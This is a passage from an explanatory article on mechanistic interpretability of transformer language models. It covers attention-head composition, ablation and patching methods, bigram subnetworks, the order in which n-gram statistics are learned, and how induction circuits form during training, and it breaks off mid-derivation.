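# Circuits for next-token prediction in transformers, and how they vary with training

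## How attention heads contribute to a next-token prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and write by repeating this prediction, adding one token each time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. People design the training, but nobody writes the procedure the trained network uses to make its predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure from the weights and the intermediate values the network computes.

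Much of the progress so far concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads work together, and researchers call such a group a circuit when they can say what it computes. The best-known one, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences. For example, after A B C A it raises the probability of B. Researchers have since tested which earlier components such circuits depend on, and how the circuits change with a different training text, random seed or architecture. Most of the vocabulary for these experiments comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed models with at most two layers.

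### One token's path through the model

For the second A in the sequence A B C A, the model starts with that token's vector from a table called the embedding matrix, $W_E$. This vector is the first term in the residual stream, a running sum at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

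Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads add information drawn from this position and earlier ones. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear step) then adds the result of a computation on this position's vector alone. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_r \text{head}_{\ell,r}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

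These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each reading. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for a fixed input this amounts to little more than multiplication by a constant.

After the last layer another matrix, $W_U$, converts the stream into one score per vocabulary item. These scores are the logits, $z$. A softmax turns them into probabilities, and the loss measures how badly the model did on the token that really followed:

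$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token}).$$

If the next token is B, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when the model gave B a probability of 0.5, and 1.39 nats when it gave B a probability of 0.25.

The final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP, so a researcher can calculate how much a given head adds directly to the logit of B. In a model with MLPs, this is only part of the head's effect, because its output also feeds into later MLPs.

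### Where a head reads and what it copies

A head has four weight matrices. At position $i$, with residual-stream vector $x_i$, it forms a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$. Every position $j$ up to and including $i$ supplies a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The match between query and key sets the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by $W_O$, goes into the stream:

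$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp\left(q_i^\top k_{j'}/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The weights $A_{ij}$ at each position add up to 1.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the output-value product $W_O W_V$ determines what a position contributes once the head attends to it. The two can be separated by running the model, recording the attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

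The separation between the query-key and output-value parts can cause errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query-key part makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The output-value part receives only "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors like this in their one-layer models.

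In those models, the output-value part of a head most often copied, meaning it raised the logit of whichever token the head attended to. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying, as measured by a summary statistic based on the eigenvalues of the output-value matrix. The statistic is imperfect because a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

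### How a later head uses an earlier one

Heads within a layer run in parallel, so they cannot use each other's output. A head in a later layer can use what an earlier head wrote, because that output stays in the residual stream unless something removes it. But the later head may not use it, since each head reads and writes only a small part of the stream and two heads can easily use parts that don't overlap.

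When two attention heads interact, the later head can read the earlier head's output through its query, key or value matrix ($W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$). The first two routes change where the later head attends. In Q-composition, the output enters through $W_Q$, so the current position matches different keys than its own token would. In K-composition, it enters through $W_K$, so an earlier position matches because of information other than its own token. In the induction circuit, which uses K-composition, a previous-token head supplies this information by attending one position back.

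V-composition acts through $W_V$ and changes what the later head copies. The pair then behaves like one additional head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. For example, two previous-token heads in a row carry information forward two positions. Elhage and colleagues thought this might explain why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. However, V-composition made little difference to the loss in the two-layer model they studied.

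The weights alone give a first indication of how far a head reads another's output. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert \, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert},$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the two products above, the superscripts mark the later and the earlier head, and the bars stand for the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). One subtracts the value expected for random matrices. The original diagram of these values was wrong: a bug in the group's software computed a related but different quantity, and the corrected version showed more composition in the model than the first had. In any case a large value means only that one head is placed to read what another writes. Whether a prediction depends on it takes an intervention to find out.

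### Circuits, ablation and patching

Draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph: some of the components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher replaces the output of some set of components $S$ with a reference value $\tilde h_S$, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares a measure of performance $M$ before and after:

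$$s_S(x) = M(x) - M(x \text{ with } h_S \text{ replaced by } \tilde h_S).$$

$M$ could be the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Setting $\tilde h_S = 0$ is called zero ablation. Mean ablation instead sets $\tilde h_S$ to the component's average output over many texts. This is less disruptive because a component may supply a constant that later layers depend on for every text, and setting it to zero does damage unrelated to the computation being studied.

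Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from a second run on a different input. For example, a model might predict B after "A B C A" and D after "A D C A". If inserting a head's output from the second run into the first moves the prediction from B towards D, that output carries the identity of the token to copy, which an ablation would not reveal. Path patching replaces only what one chosen component receives from another.

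A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is set to reference values. Barez and colleagues say that circuits in practice are seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. They also recommend comparing any ablation with an ablation of the same number of randomly chosen components, since any damage tends to degrade behaviour to some extent.

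With such a control in place, a large drop in performance after an ablation is decent evidence that the trained model uses the component on those inputs. A small drop is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. For example, suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, which would otherwise be 0, and the only rival has a logit of 0. The loss is 0.002 nats with both heads, 0.049 without one of them, and 0.693 without both. Removing either head alone therefore raises the loss by only about 0.05 nats, while removing both raises it by 0.69.

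In that example, the second head behaved the same after the first was removed, but real models can also compensate for the loss. The final layer normalisation rescales whatever remains, which can mask the loss of one of two similar heads, and later components may change their own output in response to the missing input. Researchers call this second effect the hydra effect, and Barez and colleagues list it among the reasons why finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Ablating heads jointly as well as singly helps with the masking, but it helps less with the hydra effect because researchers may not know which components compensated.

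### Two scores

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training.

The prefix-matching score covers the attention half. Feed the model a sequence of random tokens that repeats, and let $e(i)$ be the earlier position of the token now at position $i$. Then average the attention a head pays to the position just after it, over the set $R$ of repeated positions:

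$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} A_{i,\,e(i)+1}.$$

In the sequence A B C A B, the second A should attend to the first B, and the second B to C. If the attention weights there are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is their average, 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly would have weights of 0.25 and 0.2, for a score of 0.225, and in a sequence of several hundred tokens its score would be close to zero. In ordinary text, a head could attend to the right place merely because the token there is a plausible continuation, so the test uses random tokens.

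A head's prefix-matching score doesn't measure what the head does with the token it attends to. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies text literally, which scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on a separate test of copying. Another head, active in translation, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

The token-loss difference describes a whole model. It is the average loss at about the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at about the 500th:

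$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

Olsson and colleagues write the subtraction in both orders. In the order used here, a larger difference means that more context helps more. In their models with two or more layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 1.5 times as high late in the text as it is early on.

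This is a rather blunt measure of learning from context. It can increase because the model got worse. Ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads increased it, apparently because ordinary prediction suffered and context could then help more. It also differs from few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues expect the two to correlate on average, but a head could still affect one and hardly affect the other.

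### Needed to run and needed to form

Every intervention so far acts on a model with fixed weights and can show that a circuit needs a component while the model runs. Testing whether the circuit needed that component to develop requires changing the training.

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying training itself, similarly distinguishes between asking why a model gave some output and asking why it developed the behaviour. It cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues on language models that suddenly acquire an internal representation of syntax. Chen and colleagues shifted when this happened and found that acquiring the representation brought on a later jump in grammatical ability, which ablating the finished model could not have shown.

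Either dependence can exist without the other. A component might make a circuit easier to learn and then drop out of its computation, so that ablating it at the end of training would have no effect. Or a trained model might rely entirely on a component, even though a model trained without it would have learned another way to make the same prediction. Components can also be left over from earlier in training. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to a single class of output. Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons, which had seemed a promising way to understand what networks compute, harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues traced them to an early stage of training.

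Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small trained models, and the models lost most of the benefit they got from context. In a separate experiment, they changed the architecture before training so that induction was easier to learn, and the benefit of context appeared earlier. They also repeated the removals on checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which shows when the models began using the heads. Even removing the heads at every checkpoint would show only how much the model depends on them at run time at each stage of training.

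### Three senses of "the same circuit"

Claims that a circuit recurs in another model can mean different things. The weakest is that the two models behave alike, for example that both continue repeated random sequences, which doesn't show that they use the same mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, of induction that doesn't rely on a previous-token head. Instead, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its *position* into the stream, and a later head uses Q-composition to attend to the token after that position. Induction heads of both types can get a high prefix-matching score, so the score doesn't show which mechanism a head uses.

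A stronger claim is that the models use the same algorithm, meaning the same intermediate steps in the same order, even if different components carry them out. Barez and colleagues call this weak universality. They judge it better supported than strong universality, which holds that the internal representations also converge. Biderman and colleagues are more cautious and point to settings where even the high-level mechanism varies widely between runs.

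Two circuits are the same in the strictest sense if they use the same heads. This can be checked directly between two checkpoints of one training run, because head 5 of layer 3 is the same set of weights at an earlier and a later time. Between two runs that start from different random weights, a head's number within its layer means nothing, because the model adds up the outputs of all heads in a layer and shuffling them would not change any prediction. Such runs can still be compared by how many heads play a role and which layers they are in, though these can vary too. Rivière and Trott, whose work Biderman and colleagues cite, found that the heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of a word were in different layers from one random seed to the next.

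## Predicting from the current token alone

The simplest prediction from context uses only the current token. If "of" occurs 1,000 times in a text and "the" follows it 250 times, a model that counts pairs gives "the" a probability of 0.25 after "of". This is a bigram prediction, $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$. An n-gram prediction uses the previous $n-1$ tokens, so a unigram prediction uses no context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

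A bigram prediction requires no information from other positions, so a transformer can make one without any attention heads. Elhage and colleagues started with a transformer that has no layers. Its logits are the product $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, and at best they approximate the bigram log-probabilities. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to logits, which seems to cover pairs that more general rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". MLPs can also contribute to bigram predictions, since each works on one position's vector at a time.

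### Finding the weights that predict bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for the weights that make bigram predictions. They used GPT-2 and Pythia, a series of transformers that the research group EleutherAI released with their checkpoints. The largest model they searched was Pythia 1B, which has about a billion weights.

They froze the trained weights and gave each one a multiplier between 0 and 1. Then they adjusted the multipliers, which together form a mask $M$, to minimise

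$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(p_{\text{bigram}},\, \text{model}_M\big) + \lambda \frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|}.$$

The first term is small when the masked model's predictions match the bigram probabilities. The second term is the average multiplier, which penalises keeping weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. During the search, Chang and Bergen gradually pushed the multipliers towards 0 or 1, so that by the end each weight was either kept or removed. The kept weights form the bigram subnetwork. They did not mask the embedding, the unembedding ($W_U$) or the layer normalisation.

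Chang and Bergen computed the surprisal of each token (the loss on that token alone) and correlated the subnetwork's surprisals with those of a true bigram model. In all eight models, the best subnetwork reached a correlation of at least 0.96, while the full models' correlations were between 0.58 and 0.74. Correlation ignores scale, so a subnetwork could score well and still be too confident, but they report similar patterns when comparing cross-entropies.

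The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. A much smaller set did nearly as well in the larger models. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million of 805 million weights (0.17 per cent, excluding embeddings) gave a correlation of 0.96. In GPT-2 large, 0.10 per cent was enough for 0.95. The share was far higher in small models, at 8.5 per cent in Pythia 160M.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the same search also works fairly well on weights that have never been trained. Chang and Bergen ran it on several versions of each model, this time with no penalty for keeping weights:

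| Correlation with bigram surprisal | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Subnetwork of a random model | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Subnetwork of a random model with trained embeddings | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Trained embeddings with no layers between them | 0.31 | 0.63 |

Here "embeddings" means both $W_E$ and $W_U$, which evidently contain much of the information about which token follows which. The direct path between them is not enough for bigram prediction, but adding suitably selected random layer weights can make it enough. So finding a bigram subnetwork doesn't show that training built a bigram mechanism into the layers.

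Removing the subnetwork from the full model is a better test. When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork, they ruined the model. GPT-2 large, for instance, produced only line breaks. Removing the same number of random weights from each part of each layer hardly changed the loss. Removing the bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that they had selected to reproduce the full model's own predictions. In Pythia 1B, the two subnetworks shared 15 times as many weights as expected by chance.

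This is good evidence that the trained models need these weights to run, but weaker evidence that the weights are specifically for predicting bigrams. The random sets matched the subnetwork in the number and location of weights, but not in their magnitude or how heavily the model used them. A model that can only produce line breaks has also lost more than its bigram statistics. Chang and Bergen say that other weights might also produce bigram predictions.

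### From the current token to the next one

The first layer's MLP holds more of the subnetwork than any other part of the model. Across all layers of the fully trained Pythia 1B, MLPs hold 82.1 per cent of the subnetwork's weights and attention heads hold 17.9 per cent. Most of the attention weights are in the value and output matrices, which don't affect where a head attends. Chang and Bergen suggest that these matrices may store facts about token pairs, or that the subnetwork needs them to keep its activations consistent with the full model's. When they searched an untrained model, the subnetwork was already concentrated in the first MLP, so training alone cannot explain the concentration.

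There is independent evidence that the first layer has a special role. The residual-stream vector starts as the current token's embedding and must end up matching the rows of $W_U$ for likely next tokens. To find where this change happens, Chang and Bergen recorded the activations of 128,000 tokens at every layer. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its activations back to the embeddings and another forward to the final activations, then calculated how much each map rotates the activations.

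A map's eigenvalues are complex numbers $a + bi$. The size of each eigenvalue gives the stretching, and its angle gives the rotation. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$ has eigenvalues $\pm i$ and rotates every vector by 90 degrees, while a map that only doubles every vector doesn't rotate them. Chang and Bergen measured a map's rotation by the median angle of its eigenvalues.

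In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the rotation back to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final activations from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. By this measure, a single layer leaves the vector closer to the next token than to the current one. The bigram subnetworks showed the same change. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the rotation to the final activations fell from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. The effect was weaker in Pythia 1B's subnetwork, but still stronger than in random subnetworks of the same size.

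Chang and Bergen don't claim that the model makes a bigram prediction in its first layer and refines it afterwards, because there is no reliable way to read a prediction out of an early layer. Applying $W_U$ directly to the activations (the "logit lens") works poorly in early layers. The "tuned lens" first passes the activations through a fitted linear map, but such a map can produce bigram predictions by itself. In Pythia 1B, a map that Chang and Bergen applied to the embeddings, before any layer had run, reached a correlation of 0.94.

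### Short contexts first

Early in training, the whole model behaves much like these subnetworks. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from different seeds. After 100 steps (weight updates), 99.8 per cent of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of their continuations contained the phrase "of the first". The models' surprisals were closest to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn.

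Such resemblances need some care, because n-gram predictions of different lengths overlap. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits the bigram log-probability into two parts:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \text{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1}).$$

A bigram model's log-probability for the next token is the sum of that token's log frequency and its pointwise mutual information with the current token. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more likely the current token makes the next one. A model that has learned only token frequencies will therefore correlate somewhat with bigram predictions.

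Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, got round this by changing the test text. They generated sequences from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training data, so that each sequence contained only those statistics and was otherwise random. They then measured the loss on these sequences for checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The loss reached its first low on unigram text before it did on bigram text. Both lows came between steps 64 and 256, after which the loss rose until about step 1,000. It later fell again, and by then the 12-billion-parameter model predicted tokens late in a sequence better than early ones, which suggests that it was picking up the statistics from the sequence itself. The random seed made very little difference to the loss curves.

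When the bigram stage occurs depends on how it is measured. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that, on natural text, Pythia's correlation with bigram and trigram probabilities peaks at around step 1,000. The bigram subnetworks peak later. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights of Pythia 1B could reach a bigram correlation of 0.95 at step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model had started to move away from bigrams. By the last step, 143,000, the same number of weights reached only 0.92. They suggest that the model may reuse some of these weights for finer predictions, which makes the bigram part harder to isolate.

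More recent work extends this learning order to much longer contexts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much context a model needed for each token in a text to reach 90 per cent of its full-context performance. Tokens that needed less context were learned earlier on average, and this trend extended to tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. Trained models still retain the early statistics. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode token frequency along a single direction, which appears in Pythia within the first few thousand training steps.

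### The same phases without attention

All of these models are transformers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked whether the order depends on the architecture. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia alongside similar-sized Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention heads to look back at earlier tokens and instead carry a summary of the text so far, updating it at each token. They trained each type with six seeds, and for a given seed all three models saw the same text in the same order. They also included existing Pythia and GPT-2 models, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

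The test used tens of thousands of words in sentences that were not in the training data. Every model's correlation with n-gram probabilities peaked first for $n = 1$, then for $n = 2$, and so on up to $n = 5$. As a model moved towards longer n-grams, it moved away from shorter ones, and larger models moved further.

Because the n-gram measures overlap, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted the model's log-probability for each word from three things at once: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning was to that of the preceding words. Three phases recurred in all the models:

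1. The weight on frequency rises steeply and the weight on meaning rises with it, while the weight on 5-grams dips slightly below zero.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on 5-grams climbs.
3. The weights level off.

Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models entered them before the larger. Late in training, the models still gave frequent words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified.

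Together, the three predictors explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. They reached that figure at the peak of the first phase, when the models had learned little besides word frequency. The share then fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above half. The evidence on Mamba and RWKV is limited to small models trained on about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia.

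### Why a shared order is not a shared circuit

From step 80 on, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 newly trained models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. This shows that the models behave similarly, but not that they work alike inside, and even their behaviour is less uniform than the correlation suggests.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, point out that two unigram models have almost perfectly correlated surprisals even if one is much more confident than the other. They compared full probability distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

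$$D(p \,\Vert\, p') = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{p'(v)},$$

which is zero only when two models give every token the same probability. Across five seeds each of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned token frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart, just when they began to use context, although the loss of every run was still falling. After that the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. Thus the runs pass through the same stages, but at first they make different use of context.

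A program without a neural network could also go through these stages. Suppose it stores counts of word sequences and falls back on a shorter sequence whenever it has not seen the longer one. With little text, it relies mostly on word frequencies. As the text grows, it sees more pairs and then more triples, so its predictions shift from unigrams to bigrams to trigrams. The order may largely reflect which statistics are easiest to learn from text, and Michaelov and colleagues likewise suggest that the prediction task itself may be the decisive factor.

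Within a transformer, too, bigram predictions can come from several places. Chang and Bergen found their subnetworks mainly in the first MLP. They also discuss work by Voita and colleagues, who found neurons in all layers of another model family that respond to a particular token and promote its usual successors. Michaelov and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether Mamba and RWKV contain anything like a bigram subnetwork.

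The order in which abilities appear also doesn't show that a later one needs an earlier one. Michaelov and colleagues cite two studies in which induction heads and other heads that use n-grams from the prompt appeared only after the model had learned n-grams from its training data. That could mean that induction builds on bigram prediction, or just that it takes longer to learn. To tell these apart, one would have to prevent or delay bigram learning and see whether induction heads still form.

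## The induction circuit and the earlier heads it needs

The induction circuit can draw on a pairing that appears only in the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists people and cities, "Anna Oslo Ben Lima", and later repeats "Anna". The circuit can use the earlier pairing to predict "Oslo". A bigram model gives "Oslo" almost no probability here, because it rarely follows "Anna" in ordinary text.

### From "Anna Oslo" to a prediction

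We treat each name as one token. In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from "Oslo" to the position before it and copies the identity of "Anna" into the residual stream at the "Oslo" position. The vector there now carries both tokens, in parts of the stream that a later head can read separately. The head does the same at every position, so the "Ben" position gets "Oslo" and the "Lima" position gets "Ben".

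At the second "Anna", the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote to the stream, so the key at the "Oslo" position represents "Anna" and matches the query. The head therefore attends to the "Oslo" position. Its value matrix reads the "Oslo" token there, and its output raises the logit of "Oslo".

Without the previous-token head, the key at "Oslo" would represent only "Oslo". The query would best match the first "Anna", and the induction head would copy "Anna" instead. The previous token's identity must be in the residual stream before the induction head computes its keys, so a one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit without a change to how it computes keys.

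How much attention "Oslo" gets depends on how many other positions compete for it. Suppose the match has a score of 5 going into the softmax and every other position has a score of 0. With 10 positions and with 100 positions, the attention on the match is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+9} \approx 0.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^5}{e^5+99} \approx 0.60.$$

With 1,000 positions, the matching position gets 13 per cent of the attention. For it to keep 94 per cent among 100 positions, its score would have to rise from 5 to 7.4.

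This affects the prediction quite a lot. Suppose full attention would add 4 to the logit of "Oslo", the other positions contribute nothing relevant, and "Oslo" would have a probability of 1 per cent without the head. The head then raises that probability to about 30 per cent with 10 positions, but only to about 10 per cent with 100.

In a small enough model, both steps are visible in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no MLPs, to read a list of item-label pairs and give the label of one of the items. Because the model had only 32 tokens and 32 positions, they could tabulate the attention scores for every combination. In the first layer, the largest scores were between each position and the one before it. In the second layer, they were between each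 token and the copy of it that the first head had made. The output layer raised the score of whatever the second head retrieved.

### The abrupt change early in training

Induction heads form suddenly. In the multi-layer models that Olsson and colleagues tracked, the heads appeared in the same short period in which the models began to benefit more from context. The training loss also had a bump during this period.

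That the two happened together is weak evidence that one caused the other, since anything else that formed in the same period would fit just as well. The ablations and the change of architecture are stronger evidence, but the ablations covered only small models. Olsson and colleagues summarised the strength of their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
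|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some of the benefit of context | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The most often cited claim, that induction heads explain most learning from context in large language models, was a hypothesis. It also required the heads to do more than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads in large models match similar tokens as well as identical ones, so that an earlier pair A\* B\*, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B, can raise the probability of B after A. They argued that a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation for why many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones. But the measurements might still change smoothly if large models had the same induction heads as small ones and also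 learned from context in other ways.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training to find out why the change is abrupt, which an ablation at a checkpoint doesn't explain. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of the form A 0 B 1 A, where A and B are images of handwritten characters and 0 and 1 are their labels. The correct answer here is 0. They assigned the labels at random in each sequence, so the model could not get the answer by remembering earlier sequences. Most runs used 50 characters and five labels.

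At first the model's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, because it had learned to split its prediction between the two labels in the sequence. Guessing among all five labels would have given 20 per cent. Then the loss fell suddenly, induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels that Singh and colleagues had left out of training, so it had learned a general procedure.

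They suspected that the circuit consists of parts that are of little use without each other. A toy model shows why this would produce a plateau. Singh and colleagues used vectors, but three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are enough to show the effect. Suppose training adjusts them until their product is 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc.$$

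The second expression is how strongly training pushes $a$ upwards. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are both small. If $c$ already has its final value of 1, the push is 0.1. If $b$ and $c$ are both 1, the push is 0.9, and $a$ approaches its final value smoothly, with no plateau.

By the same reasoning, if all but one of a circuit's parts already work, the remaining part should improve smoothly. Singh and colleagues therefore used a method they call clamping, in which they inserted the activations that a working part would produce throughout training and let the model learn the rest. For these runs they kept only one second-layer head, Head 3, the strongest induction head in the full model.

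| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then an abrupt fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention pattern of one previous-token head | Everything else | Similar to the run with nothing clamped |
| Previous-token attention and copying | Matching and output copying | Abrupt fall over about 75,000 iterations |
| Output copying | Previous-token head and matching | Small plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
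| Previous-token head and output copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Output copying | Smooth exponential |

They concluded that three parts interact. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the query to that copy, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and assumed that the third was easy. In these models, copying the label also involved some V-composition, meaning that part of what the induction head copied came through other first-layer heads.

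Giving the model a perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference to the abrupt change, so the change did not simply depend on a head learning to attend one position back. Clamping the head's output as well made the fall in loss considerably shorter. However, in that run Singh and colleagues also separated the first layer's output from the rest of the residual stream, which may account for some of the speed-up. Clamping also doesn't test whether the induction head could have formed without a previous-token head, because it supplies that head's output instead of blocking it.

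The three parts also help explain when the change occurs. With more characters to tell apart, the abrupt fall came later, and clamping showed that matching had become slower to learn but copying had not. With more labels, copying became much slower to learn instead. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they didn't test this.

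### Spare heads

All eight heads in the full model's second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads. Removing any one of them after training hardly changed the accuracy. Even without Head 3, the model was right about 98 per cent of the time. It was also right about 98 per cent of the time when Head 3 was the only second-layer head left, so either Head 3 or the other seven together could do nearly all of the task.

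The spare heads were not necessary for learning the task either. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same initial weights once for each second-layer head, with only that head active in the layer. Every run reached near-perfect accuracy, though later than the full model. Head 3 learned fastest alone, which may be why it became the strongest head in the full model. For the other heads, speed alone was a poor predictor of when they emerged in the full model. Head 1 emerged second there but was the third slowest alone, perhaps because Head 3 had helped it emerge.

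The first layer was also redundant. Each of its three previous-token heads was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. There was no fixed pairing between previous-token heads and induction heads.

By the end of training, the first-layer heads affected accuracy almost entirely through the second layer. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but left the second layer's attention and values unchanged, accuracy fell by just 0.01 percentage points. At earlier checkpoints, that direct contribution helped reduce the loss, so the first-layer heads were of some use before the circuit was complete, unlike the parts in the toy model.

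### Which part forms first

Muşat and colleagues proved that in a simplified model the previous-token head forms last, even though the induction head uses its output.

Their simplified transformer has two single-head layers and joins each layer's output to the stream as a separate block, instead of adding it. They started all weights at zero and assumed that the vectors for items, labels and positions have no preferred direction. With vectors of dimension $D$ the model has $28D^2$ weights, but under these assumptions they showed that only 19 independent quantities ever change. In training runs, only three of the 19 became large:

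- $\alpha$, how strongly the first layer attends from each label to the item before it
- $\beta$, how strongly the second layer matches the final item to the items that the first layer retrieved
- $\gamma$, how strongly the output layer copies the label that the second layer retrieved

When they trained the model with only these three, the induction head formed in much the same way, and even slightly sooner. They then proved that the three pass a value of ½ in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. For a list of $N$ pairs, the times are

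$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2),$$

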